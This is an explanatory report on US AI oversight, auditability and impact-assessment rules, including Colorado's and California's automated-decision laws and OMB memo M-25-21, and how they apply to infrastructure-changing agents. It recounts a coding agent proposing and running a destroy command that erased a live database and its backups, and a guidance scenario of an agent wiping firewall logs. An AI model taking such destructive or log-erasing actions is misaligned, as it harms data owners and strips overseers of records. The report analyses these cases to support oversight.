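# US federal and state rules and proposals on AI oversight, auditability and impact assessment, and how they apply to agents that change infrastructure

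## The three duties, and what it means for an agent to change infrastructure

Since 2019, Congress, federal agencies and state legislatures in the United States have proposed or adopted many separate rules on artificial intelligence (AI). Some apply to the companies that train the largest models, some to government offices, and others to any employer, lender or insurer that uses software to help make decisions about people. Three duties recur: to study what an AI system may do before using it (impact assessment), to ensure that a person can step in (human oversight), and to keep records that an outsider can check (auditability).

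Most drafters of these rules had in mind either decisions about people or the makers of the largest models. AI agents fit neither category very well. An agent is software that uses an AI model to plan and then acts on other systems for a person or organisation. Engineers now let agents change servers, networks, permissions and databases. Whether such a change harms nobody or takes a hospital offline, it is often unclear which rule applies, if any.

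### Three duties that can exist apart

An impact assessment is a written study of how an AI system may affect people, completed before the system is used and updated afterwards. Human oversight means that a person has both the authority and the practical ability to review, stop or reverse what the system does. A system is auditable if it leaves records that let someone else establish what it did, when, and on whose authority.

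A hospital can meet any one of the three duties without meeting the other two. Suppose it has an agent close staff accounts that nobody has used for 60 days. The hospital might first write a study warning that agency nurses with irregular shifts could lose access to patient charts, then let the agent run overnight with nobody on duty and no log. That is assessment without oversight or auditability. It might instead skip the study and have an administrator approve each closure on a screen that keeps no history, which is oversight without the other two. Or it might let the agent run alone and copy every closure to a log the agent cannot edit. If a nurse complains, the hospital can then establish how the agent locked her out, but it has auditability without an assessment that could have identified the risk or a person who could have stopped the closure.

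The definition of oversight requires "practical ability", so a stop button that nobody can reach in time does not meet it. The main government advice on the subject is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by the Australian Signals Directorate jointly with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US National Security Agency, and counterparts in Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It recommends live monitoring and interruption during a task, mandatory human approval for decision steps, and audit and reversal afterwards. It also warns that agents can work faster than people can monitor them.

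Auditability is the easiest of the three to overestimate, because almost every computer system keeps some kind of log. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from accountability, which is the goal of determining whether a system complied with policy and who was responsible, and from auditing, which is the work of reconstructing events. According to the paper, an auditor must be able to answer five questions: what the agent did, under what circumstances, whether that broke a policy, which person or component is responsible, and whether the records are reliable. A log can be inadequate for answering most of these. For example, if it shows that an agent queried a database but omits the query and the result, nobody can reconstruct the action. The paper also proves that if a rule depends on a field the log never captures, such as who gave approval, nobody can determine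 from the log whether the operator followed the rule, however many events it contains.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) treats a log's integrity (nobody altered the entries) and its completeness (no entry is missing) as separate conditions. An operator who holds the signing key could delete embarrassing entries and re-sign the shortened log, and the signature would still be valid.

### Developers and deployers

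A developer builds or trains an AI model or system. A deployer uses one in its own operations. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1424*, on the deletion of an online course platform's live database, lists Anthropic as the developer and the engineer Alexey Grigorev as the deployer. One organisation can be both. A bank that buys access to a model and builds its own agent around it has developed the agent, though not the model, and also deploys it. Each statute defines these roles separately, so a company in that position needs to read the definitions closely.

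Developers and deployers control different things, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) divides the work of auditability accordingly. Developers build the logging that captures an agent's inputs, tool calls, parameters, outputs and reasoning. Deployers configure that logging for their own setting, protect it against tampering and set up alerts. Where several agents work together, whoever runs the coordinating software has to keep the audit trail coherent. Neither developers nor deployers can easily do the other's share, because a deployer cannot log what the product doesn't expose and a developer doesn't know which of a customer's databases is live.

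### Drafts, bills and law

A binding rule imposes legal obligations and a senator's proposal does not, though news coverage often puts the two side by side.

| Instrument | What it is | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion draft | Text that a legislator circulates for comment before introducing it | None |
| Bill | Text that a legislator has formally introduced | None until it completes the legislative process and becomes law |
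| Statute | A bill that has become law | Binds those it covers from its effective date, unless the legislature repeals or delays it or a court blocks it |
| Agency rule | A requirement that an agency issues under a power that a statute gives it, usually after public comment | Binding within the limits of that power |
| Executive order | An instruction from a president or governor to the executive branch | Binds agencies; reaches private firms mostly through contracts and through what agencies then do |
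| Voluntary guidance | Advice from an agency or another body | None by itself, though a contract or a statute can make it binding |

Few federal AI bills have become statutes. On 3 August 2026, Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selective list, listed one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which requires platforms to remove non-consensual sexual images within 48 hours of notice. Most of the consumer-protection bills on the list had only been introduced. The Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act, which covers sexually explicit forgeries, in January 2026, but it was still a bill in August.

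Presidents can make and undo executive orders more quickly. President Biden signed a broad order on AI in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The joint guidance on agents, which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May, is voluntary. It recommends that organisations use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, but a company does not break the law merely by ignoring this advice.

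Federal bills that have not become law also lapse when the last session of a Congress adjourns for good, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Sessions, Adjournments, and Recesses of Congress* (2016). Even bills that have cleared committee lapse unless a member reintroduces them, according to *What happens to bills the Senate has not addressed* (2010), from Senator Bingaman's office. The 119th Congress ends in early January 2027, so a federal AI bill pending in December 2026 has about four weeks left. State bills typically lapse at a legislature's final adjournment too, according to MultiState's *2026 Legislative Session Dates*. State statutes stay in force, although a federal statute can displace them, which is called preemption.

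### How an agent changes a computing system

Many engineers now describe the servers, networks and permissions they want in text files, and a tool makes the real systems match, so they no longer set up servers by hand. This practice is called infrastructure as code, and HashiCorp's Terraform is a popular tool for it. An agent that uses Terraform goes through roughly six steps.

First, the agent reads the state of the system. Terraform keeps a state file that records which real objects belong to which lines of code, and HashiCorp's *What is Terraform?* calls this file a source of truth. If the file is missing or out of date, every later step relies on incorrect information about the system.

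The agent then writes the change as code. In a team it usually submits the edit as a pull request, a proposed change that others can review before merging it into the shared files. Agents can also make changes through software libraries, typed commands or a provider's web portal, as those built by Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) did in *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents*. The route affects oversight because a typed command or a click can take effect without anyone seeing a proposal first, and a change through the portal can leave Terraform's state file out of date.

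The next step is a preview. Terraform's plan command compares the code with the real systems and lists what applying the code would create, alter or destroy, without changing anything. The list can include changes the user didn't expect. Yang and colleagues point out that moving a virtual machine on Microsoft's Azure cloud from the "standard" to the cheaper "spot" type means destroying the machine and building a new one, while a user might well expect a live update.

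At the fourth step, a person may approve the plan, or it may run without approval. According to HashiCorp's *Terraform workflow for provisioning infrastructure*, the apply command creates a new plan by default and prompts for confirmation unless someone has told it to skip that. Only a saved plan fixes the exact changes that a reviewer saw. If a reviewer approves an unsaved plan and the apply command later runs without confirmation, the changes it makes may differ from those approved. The agent may also have its own permission settings. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, reports that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can choose when it must ask for permission, and that some prefer to let it continue without asking because that saves time.

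The agent then applies the change with a credential, a key or token that the cloud provider accepts. The credential's permissions limit the damage the agent can do. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise giving every agent its own identity and the fewest permissions its task needs. If an agent borrows an engineer's key instead, the provider may well log the change under the engineer's name. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) distinguishes access control, which governs what data a system may reach, from action control, which governs what it may do when it acts. For example, an agent with legitimate access to a database should not necessarily be allowed to delete it.

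Last, the change should leave a log. The joint guidance includes a scenario in which an insider asks an update agent to install a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it. The agencies therefore advise running agents where they have no write access to logs.

In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Grigorev describes a case where these steps failed together. On 26 February 2026 he was using Claude Code to move a new website to Amazon's cloud. To save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, he put it in the same Terraform setup as his course platform, against the agent's advice. The state file was on his old computer, so Terraform treated the existing systems as absent and began to build everything again. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources, stopped the agent, and asked it to remove the duplicates. He then copied over his old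 files. The agent unpacked them, which put back a state file describing the live platform, and proposed Terraform's destroy command as a cleaner way to finish the job. Grigorev thought that sounded logical and let it run. The command deleted the network, the database with two and a half years of coursework, and the automatic backups. Amazon's staff found a copy that he could not see and restored it a day later.

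Grigorev had oversight, at least in form. He was watching, and he had stopped the same agent earlier that evening after seeing an alarming list. The second time, he had a plausible explanation but had not read a plan. Even a one-page assessment might have included a check of what else shared the setup. The records, though, were good enough to establish afterwards what had happened. He now reviews every plan and runs the commands himself.

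Agents now change infrastructure routinely. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe, 2026) examined 349,156 infrastructure pull requests on GitHub. Those with signs of an agent rose from under 100 a month before May 2025 to 8,057 in May 2026, more than a fifth of that month's total. In most of them, the agent's part showed only in traces within the commits, which makes it harder to establish who did what. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (Soualhi and Suleiman, 2026) found that 43 to 56% of merged agent pull requests that touched both an application and the infrastructure it runs on had no outside review. The data in this second study come from public projects in June and July 2025, and a merged change does not always go live, so the figures are weak evidence of practice inside a bank or a power company.

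### Two meanings of infrastructure

Engineers use "infrastructure" to mean computing systems, including servers, networks, permissions and databases. In law and policy the word more often means critical infrastructure, systems such as power, water and communications whose failure would endanger security, the economy or public health. Grigorev's course platform was infrastructure only in the engineer's sense. An AI model that forecasts the next day's demand for a grid operator works within critical infrastructure but changes no computing system. Both meanings apply when an agent changes the firewall in front of a water plant's pumps, or the settings of the pumps themselves. A rule on "infrastructure" may therefore cover a simple forecasting tool at a utility but not an agent that can erase a company's records.

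### Five questions that sort the rules

An organisation can find the rules that matter to it by asking five yes-or-no questions about a system. A city water department that lets an agent manage its control network answers yes to at least three.

1. **Does the system help decide about a person?** Rules on consequential decisions cover jobs, credit, housing, health care, education and similar matters, and each statute has its own list. A system may fall under them even if it only recommends and a human signs.
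2. **Is the user a government body or its contractor?** Federal agencies have a category of "high-impact" AI, for uses that need extra safeguards, and contract terms can pass duties on to suppliers.
3. **Is an agent acting on a network?** This is the only question to which an American firm in Grigorev's position would answer yes. The joint guidance covers such a firm, with its advice on agent identities, a registry and logs, but does not bind it.
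4. **Does the organisation train frontier models?** These are models above a statutory threshold of training computation, usually 10^26 operations. The duties fall on the developer, and a firm that merely buys access to such a model does not take them on by doing so.
5. **Does the system control critical infrastructure or a regulated computer system?** The second group includes systems whose records a regulator already relies on, such as a drug maker's production records. Here the binding rule may be much older than AI agents and may never mention AI, yet still require someone to test, approve and record the change.

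## Assessing impact when AI helps decide about people

Most American proposals for impact assessments start from a case in which software scores someone's application for a job, a loan or an apartment, and the person is refused without being told that software was involved. Rules on consequential decisions apply once an AI system plays a large enough part in the decision. They differ on how large that part must be and on whether the company must assess the system before using it. As of December 2026, Congress has not required private companies in general to do such assessments. Colorado repealed its requirement before it applied, and California's is in force, but its first deadlines have not yet passed.

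### The Algorithmic Accountability Act

Since 2019, Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Yvette Clarke have sponsored the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which would make large companies assess their automated decisions. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025), an advocacy group, has backed the bill from the start. It has lapsed with every Congress, and its sponsors have reintroduced it each time. LegiScan's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2025), a bill-tracking page, shows the current Senate version, S. 2164, still in the Commerce Committee. The House version, H.R. 5511, has 31 sponsors, all Democrats, and LegiScan lists it as pending in Energy and Commerce. Both will lapse with this Congress, but the text is useful because it describes in unusual detail what an assessment should contain.

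Under the U.S. Senate's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2025), coverage depends on size and role. The bill applies to a company that uses an automated system to make critical decisions if the company meets one of three tests:

- it averages more than $50 million a year in gross receipts, or has an equity value above $250 million;
- it uses identifying information about more than a million consumers, households or devices to develop or run such systems;
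- a company that meets either of those tests substantially owns or controls it.

The thresholds for suppliers are much lower, at $5 million in receipts or $25 million in equity value, provided the supplier expects one of the larger companies to use its system for critical decisions. The bill defines "deploy" to include offering a system for sale, so many of the companies it treats as deploying would ordinarily be called developers. A company that falls below the thresholds stays covered for three years.

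The bill is also limited to companies under the jurisdiction of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), whose own statute exempts banks, federal credit unions and common carriers. A mortgage company would therefore have to assess its loan scoring, but a national bank would not.

A critical decision is one with a "legal, material, or similarly significant effect on a consumer's life" relating to access to a listed service, or to its cost, terms or availability. The list covers education, employment, essential utilities, family planning, financial services, health care, housing and legal services, and the FTC could add others. The assessment would run before and after deployment, and it has thirteen parts:

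1. For a new process, evaluate how the company made the decision before, what harm the old way did, and why the company needs the new one.
2. Record whom the company consulted, when and on what terms, and which recommendations it rejected and why.
3. Test privacy risks and security measures on a continuing basis.
4. Test performance in trials and in real use, compare the two, and measure differences by race, sex, age, disability and other characteristics, including combinations of them.
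5. Train staff on harms that similar systems have caused.
6. Consider whether to limit or prohibit some uses, for instance through licence terms.
7. Document the data: its source, quality and representativeness, any consent, and the alternatives considered.
8. Evaluate consumers' rights, including notice, opt-out, explanation and appeal, and keep a record of complaints.
9. Identify likely material harms and the steps taken against them, and justify any harm left in place.
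10. Keep the dates of tests and deployment, with a contact for each team involved.
11. Identify tools or resources that would improve the system or the assessment.
12. List the requirements the company tried and failed to meet, with reasons.
13. Carry out any other study the FTC calls for.

Every part applies only "to the extent possible", which lets a reluctant company do much less than the bill describes. Part 12 limits this somewhat, since the list of failures goes to the regulator. The bill has strict requirements for assessment and fairly strict ones for records, which a company must keep for three years after it retires the system. It requires little human oversight. A company must evaluate whether people can contest a decision or opt out, but it doesn't have to provide a human reviewer.

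The full assessment would stay private. The FTC would receive a summary report before a new system goes into use and another each year, covering the decision, the test results, the data, the likely harms and the unmet requirements. The FTC would publish a small part of this in a searchable public register. Under the U.S. Senate text, a violation would count as an unfair or deceptive practice, and state attorneys general could sue. The bill would not override state law, and it would give the FTC at least 50 technologists and up to 25 more enforcement staff. The FTC would have two years to write the regulations, which would take effect two years after that.

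Two other federal bills, neither of which has become law, go further on particular points. The AI Civil Rights Act would prohibit algorithms that have a discriminatory effect, even an unintended one. It would require an independent audit when an initial check finds that harm is plausible, and it would let individuals sue. The No Robot Bosses Act (S. 4833) covers only employment and aims to stop employers from relying solely on an automated system for decisions about workers. The 2023 version would also have required testing for discrimination before use and every year afterwards.

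### Colorado's first act

Colorado's SB 24-205, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 17 May 2024, enacted much of what Congress had not. It was the first comprehensive state AI law in the country, according to the privacy-law blog Byte Back (2026). The law required developers and deployers of "high-risk" systems to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Deployers also had to run a risk-management programme and write an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, discrimination risks, data, performance and post-launch monitoring.

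None of this ever applied, because the legislature replaced the act with SB 26-189 before it took effect. The act was originally due to start on 1 February 2026, but in August 2025 the legislature moved the date to 30 June 2026. FastDemocracy's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) shows that the new bill was introduced on 1 May and signed on 14 May. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*, a law firm's account, explains that this followed several years of negotiation. The table shows what changed.

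| Duty | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care against discrimination | Developers and deployers | Removed |
| Risk-management programme | Deployers | Removed |
| Impact assessment | Deployers, yearly and within 90 days of a substantial modification | Removed |
| Report of discovered discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | Removed |
| Notice before the decision | Required | Kept; a prominent public notice is enough |
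| Explanation after an adverse decision | Required | Kept, within 30 days |
| Correction of wrong personal data | Required | Kept, on request |
| Human review | Appeal, where technically feasible | Kept, on request, where commercially reasonable |
| Records | Three years after the system's final use | Three years after each decision |

Even after the repeal, the older Colorado Privacy Act still requires a data protection assessment for profiling that carries a foreseeable risk of unfair treatment or disparate impact. But it does not cover employees, job applicants or most financial institutions, and people worry most about automated decisions in employment and finance.

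### The argument over mandatory assessments

The argument for impact assessments is that they can reveal patterns a rejected applicant can't see from one decision. If a hiring tool rejects women over fifty at twice the usual rate, the pattern appears only across thousands of decisions, so a notice to each woman doesn't reveal it. Someone has to compare the groups, and usually only the company has the data. Assessing the tool before launch also catches the problem while it is easier to fix.

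Opponents of the 2024 act objected mainly to its cost. Taft reports widespread concern in the technology industry that the act would lead companies to avoid doing business in Colorado. Polis had signed it with reservations, writing that it regulated the results of AI use regardless of intent, unlike most discrimination law, and urging legislators to revise it before it took effect. Davis Polk's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Landmark AI Act*, another law firm's summary, lists the assessments, the risk programmes and the duty of care among the most controversial parts of the old act.

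Colorado's experience doesn't show what compliance would cost, because no company ever had to comply. The warnings of an exodus were predictions by companies with a stake in the outcome. The evidence on the other side isn't much better. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, complains that the state has published no quantitative estimate of what even the narrower rules will cost.

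The argument about hidden patterns is stronger. A company can now meet every duty in SB 26-189 without comparing outcomes by race or age. Opponents can fairly reply that discrimination law still applies, and that a sensible company will make the comparison anyway to defend itself in court. It is less clear whether companies will do so voluntarily, because a plaintiff could also use a written comparison that shows a gap.

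### What Colorado requires from January 2027

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers decisions about education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care, and essential government services and benefits. It applies to automated decision-making technology (ADMT), defined as technology that processes personal data and produces an output that someone uses "to make, guide, or assist" a decision about an individual. Developers must describe the technology's intended and harmful uses, training data and known limitations to deployers, give them instructions for human review, and tell them about material updates.

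Most of a deployer's duties begin after an adverse outcome, such as a refusal or materially worse terms. Within 30 days, the deployer must explain the decision and the technology's role in it, and say how to get more information, including the system's name, version and developer. The person affected may then ask for human review and for correction of wrong data, though not of "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". The reviewer must have authority to override the decision, be trained for the job, look at the primary evidence, and not default to the system's output. On paper this is strong human oversight, but it comes after the harm and only for people who ask for it.

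Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. If a violation looks fixable, the company first gets 60 days to fix it, unless it violated the act knowingly or repeatedly. The provision for this grace period expires in 2030. The act treats violations as deceptive trade practices under the Colorado Consumer Protection Act, which sets civil penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. The Colorado General Assembly gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time post, which is enough for very little investigation.

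Colorado's act sets easier terms for several sectors. A lender can rely on the adverse-action notice it already sends under federal credit law, if that notice includes the information Colorado requires. Health-care providers and plans covered by the federal health privacy law are largely exempt, except as employers. Insurers that follow Colorado's existing rules on algorithms count as compliant in their insurance business. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) advises reviewing AI vendor agreements immediately, because the act voids clauses that indemnify a developer or deployer for its own discriminatory acts.

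### "Materially influence" and the unfinished rules

The act applies only if the system's output "materially influences" the decision, meaning that the output is more than a de minimis (negligible) factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending. Clerical and trivial uses don't count.

In August 2026 the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two readings of "de minimis" and asked the public to choose between them. Under Standard 1, a factor is de minimis only if its effect is trifling, not merely because other factors mattered more. Standard 2 is more lenient toward deployers because it treats a factor as de minimis if it is not a substantial factor, and a factor may be less than substantial when independent information played a significantly larger role.

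Both versions presume material influence when the output concerns the individual, the decision-maker saw it or used it to screen data, and the decision matches it. If a landlord's manager reads an application alongside a risk score of 82 out of 100 and refuses the applicant, the draft presumes that the score influenced the refusal. Under Standard 2, the manager could rebut the presumption by showing that an independent review of pay slips and references also pointed to refusal, and that the manager had the authority and knowledge to decide on that basis.

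The interim draft of 6 October adopted Standard 2 and kept the presumption, according to Crenshaw, who objects that it still conflates correlation with causation. A competent reviewer who agrees with an accurate tool does always fall under the presumption, but it is rebuttable, and the reviewer's notes made at the time would often be enough to rebut it. In practice, a company will have to keep good records to prove that it falls outside the act. Standard 2 also has a weakness, because "not substantial" covers a good deal more than "negligible", so a court may find that the rule excuses more systems than the statute does.

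Consumer groups want stricter rules. EPIC and two allied groups told the department that deployers could use parts of the draft to evade responsibility. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that business groups at the hearing on 26 October pressed for more time to comply. The department has offered only a statement that it will focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw points out that this statement does not bind the department later.

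The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would require a refusal notice to give specific reasons and disclose any score the refusal was based on. "Internal standards" would not count as a specific reason. A company that builds a product on somebody else's covered system would have to collect the original developer's documentation and pass it to customers. The October draft would also require deployers to name their data sources, including individual data brokers, but Crenshaw wants them to name categories of sources instead.

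The act applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027, so a deployer should plan for that date. It also requires the attorney general to publish some rules by then, but none were final by early December. Davis Polk treats the act's start as conditional on the rules being finished, although the signed text contains no such condition. A pending lawsuit by the AI company xAI could still delay the start, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes.

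### California's risk assessments

California still requires the kind of assessment that Colorado dropped, but under its privacy law. California Privacy Protection Agency regulations that took effect on 1 January 2026 require a risk assessment before a business sells personal information, processes sensitive personal information, or uses automated decision-making technology for a significant decision, among other triggers. The business must state the purpose, the categories of data, how it will collect and keep them, the benefits, the harms to consumers and the safeguards. For automated decisions, it must also explain the system's logic, assumptions and limits, and how it will use the output. The assessment must record who approved it and whether the business will go ahead with the processing.

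For processing that began before 2026 and continues, businesses have until 31 December 2027 to finish the assessment. They must assess new activities before starting them. They must also review each assessment at least every three years and update it within 45 days of a material change. By 1 April 2028, an executive must attest to the agency, under penalty of perjury, that the business completed the assessments for 2026 and 2027. The agency receives counts and categories by default and can demand the full documents, which the public would not see, as under the federal bill.

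California's separate duties on automated decisions apply from 1 January 2027, the same day as Colorado's act. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, compares their scope. California's rules cover only businesses that have more than roughly $28 million in annual revenue, handle personal information on more than 100,000 consumers or households, or earn more than half their revenue from selling or sharing such information. Colorado's act has no size threshold and includes nonprofits.

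The tests of human involvement differ even more. California regulates a system only if it replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A system falls outside the rules if a reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, calls Colorado's threshold significantly lower, and the statutory text supports this. But Standard 2 narrows the difference, because a Colorado deployer would rebut the presumption with much the same evidence about the reviewer.

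Where California's rules do apply, they give people more rights. Before using the system, a business must explain what data affects the output, what role humans play, and how it will decide about someone who opts out. It must also offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. Zweifel-Keegan notes an exception for hiring or admissions systems that assess only a candidate's ability to perform, if they work for that purpose and don't unlawfully discriminate.

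### Texas, Connecticut and Illinois

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (HB 149), in force since 1 January 2026, prohibits certain purposes for AI but does not require impact assessments. Nobody may develop or deploy an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected class, or to incite people to self-harm or crime. A disparate impact does not by itself prove intent to discriminate. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and must first give notice and allow 60 days to fix the violation. The attorney general can also demand a description of a system's purpose, data, performance measures and monitoring. A company that has followed the risk-management framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) may have a defence.

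That last feature gives companies in Texas a reason to assess their systems voluntarily. The 2024 Colorado act offered something similar, but the new Colorado act does not, according to the compliance vendor GLACIS (2026). The Texas act, however, does not require companies to check whether their systems accidentally disadvantage a group, or penalize them when this happens. People disadvantaged in this way would have to rely on older discrimination law.

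Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reports that Connecticut's CART Act began to apply on 1 October 2026. Among other things, employers must disclose in the federal notices that precede mass layoffs whether AI was involved. Amendments made in 2025 to the state's privacy statute require companies that profile consumers for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects to assess the impact of processing that began on or after 1 August 2026. In Illinois, an amendment to the Human Rights Act that took effect in January 2026 prohibits employers from using AI with a discriminatory effect and requires notice to workers, but does not require an impact assessment.

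### Two agents against the triggers

Suppose a lender lets an agent manage its network, and the agent closes a port that the loan application website needs. Thousands of people lose access to credit from that lender for three days, yet none of these laws would have required an assessment of the agent.

In Colorado, the lender could point to the list of technologies that are not ADMT, which includes firewalls, networking, databases and data storage. Seyfarth, a law firm, describes the proposed rules as excluding ordinary infrastructure. But the list offers limited protection because it includes firewalls without mentioning agents that edit them. A stronger argument is that the agent's output, a rule about network traffic, is not used in a decision concerning an individual. The Colorado General Assembly also excluded activities relating to technologies for cybersecurity and system reliability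 from the definition of "consequential decision".

The first argument fails if the agent starts to judge people. An agent that reads login histories and blocks particular applicants as suspicious processes personal data and classifies individuals. The lender would then depend on the exclusions for cybersecurity and fraud prevention, which are broad, but no court has yet interpreted them. California excludes nearly the same technologies as Colorado, provided they do not replace human decision-making.

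The federal bill excludes "passive computing infrastructure", which it defines as intermediary technology that does not influence or determine the outcome of a decision. It gives networking and cybersecurity as examples. A firewall that merely carries loan applications is passive, but one that an agent uses to block selected customers probably isn't.

In the federal bill, "utilities" most naturally refers to decisions about customer accounts, such as whom to disconnect for non-payment or who must pay a deposit. But the definition covers any decision with a material effect on a consumer's life relating to the "availability" of electricity, heat, water or internet access, and it does not say that the decision must be about that consumer. An agent that chooses which neighbourhoods lose power in a shortage arguably makes a critical decision. An agent that patches a pump controller probably does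 not, even if the patch fails and the water stops, because no one used its output to decide about supply. The U.S. Senate text leaves the FTC to define "availability", so the answer would depend on regulations that the FTC has not written. Colorado's list of covered domains doesn't mention private utilities.

An agent might also change the loan-scoring system itself, for example by raising the cut-off score or replacing the model. Colorado's act covers the scoring system if its output materially influences loan decisions. The agent is still not ADMT, because it changes software rather than judging applicants. The legal significance of the change depends on how it affects the scoring system.

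If an outside developer's agent makes the change and it is a "material update", the developer must notify each lender within a reasonable time and keep the changelog and version identifiers for three years. An update is material if the developer knows or should know that it is likely to affect the system's outputs in a relevant way. The definition expressly includes changes to model parameters and default settings. Because "should know" is enough, a developer that lets an agent ship changes without reading them can't safely plead ignorance.

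If the lender built the scorer for its own use, it isn't a developer under the act, and these duties don't apply. It is still a deployer, so it must keep records "reasonably necessary" to show compliance, which "may include" changelogs and versions. The softer wording gives the lender some freedom over what to record, but an applicant who is refused can ask which version scored them. A lender whose agent updates the scorer overnight can answer only if it has recorded which version was live for each decision.

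Other laws and proposals would treat the same change differently. The 2024 Colorado act would have required a new assessment if the modification was substantial. Under the federal bill, the change would appear in the continuing assessment and the next annual summary. The FTC would learn of it in advance only if the change made the system "new", a word the bill doesn't define. California requires an updated risk assessment after a material change, but its privacy statute exempts personal information subject to the federal financial-privacy law, so the requirement doesn't reach most loan applications. Texas doesn't require the lender to study the change, and a cut-off that excludes more Black or older applicants violates HB 149 only if someone intended that result.

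## Deploying AI in a government agency

Federal agencies already have to assess their riskier uses of AI. The requirement comes from *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as memorandum M-25-21, from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agency spending and operations. The memorandum dates from 3 April 2025 and binds every executive agency, including the independent regulators. It replaced a Biden-era memorandum, M-24-10, and kept much of its content. It gives the public no rights, so a person harmed by an agency's AI cannot sue under it. It also does not cover AI in national security systems. A presidential memo of June 2026 pushes national security agencies to adopt AI faster (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*).

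### Which uses are high-impact

M-25-21 keeps its safeguards for "high-impact" AI. A use qualifies when the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on one of these:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy;
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programs;
- access to critical government resources or services;
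- human health and safety;
- critical infrastructure or public safety;
- strategic assets, including high-value property and information that the government has marked as sensitive or classified.

The memo's high-impact category covers actions, so an agent that shuts down a federal server could fall within it without making a decision about an individual, which Colorado's act requires. Human approval doesn't take a use out of the category, because an agency can find a use high-impact with or without human oversight. The memo's definition of AI excludes software that only follows human-written rules, such as a script that adds a server whenever traffic passes a set level.

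The memo also lists fifteen categories of use that it presumes to be high-impact, including medical diagnosis, crime forecasting, immigration risk assessments, fraud detection in government services, and the screening of applicants for federal jobs. The first entry covers "safety-critical functions of critical infrastructure", along with emergency services, fire-safety systems and traffic control. It includes an agent that adjusts the gates of a federal dam, but not one that maintains the dam operator's payroll server. The memo's general test is broader than this entry because it requires only a significant effect on critical infrastructure. An agent that manages the network the dam's engineers use to share readings might therefore be high-impact without being on the list, and an official who checks only the list would miss it.

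An agency can rebut the presumption. The responsible official must give written reasons to the agency's chief AI officer, who must show them to OMB on request. The agency must normally publish a summary of the reasons.

Many of these rebuttals depend on the words "principal basis". Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings Institution fellow who analysed the results, called the definition "extremely narrow" in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's policy, told FedScoop that it is much easier to establish whether AI was part of a decision than whether it was the principal basis. Their criticism is strongest for systems that advise people, because it is hard to measure how much a caseworker relied on a score. It matters less for an agent with its own credentials, because the agent's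 output is the command that changes the system.

OMB has not worded the phrase consistently. Its companion memo on purchasing restates the definition with "the primary basis", which allows only one such basis. That memo attributes its definition to M-25-21, so the broader wording should prevail. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), the Office of Personnel Management told agencies in August that AI that supports the evaluation of applicants is probably not high-impact. M-25-21 presumes that pre-employment screening is high-impact, so the two positions are consistent only if a person actually does the screening.

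### The seven minimum practices

An agency with a high-impact use must do seven things:

1. Test the AI before deployment in a way that reflects expected real-world results, and prepare a plan to reduce the risks. An agency that can't see the model or its code must test it from outside, for instance by querying it.
2. Complete an impact assessment before deployment and update it periodically.
3. Monitor the AI in use, with periodic human review where feasible, to catch harm, changes to the system and changes in how people use it.
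4. Train and assess the people who operate it.
5. Provide human oversight, and a fail-safe where practicable.
6. Give people affected by AI-enabled decisions a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.
7. Let users and the public submit feedback, where appropriate, and use it.

The impact assessment has seven parts. It must state the AI's purpose and its expected benefit over the agency's existing process, supported by metrics or qualitative analysis. It must describe the data and explain why the data and the model suit the task. It must also cover potential effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, along with any planned mitigation. It needs a summary of costs and savings and a schedule for reassessment, including after significant modifications. Someone inside the agency who did not help develop the AI must review the assessment, and the reviewer's comments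 go into the file. A named individual must sign to accept the risk.

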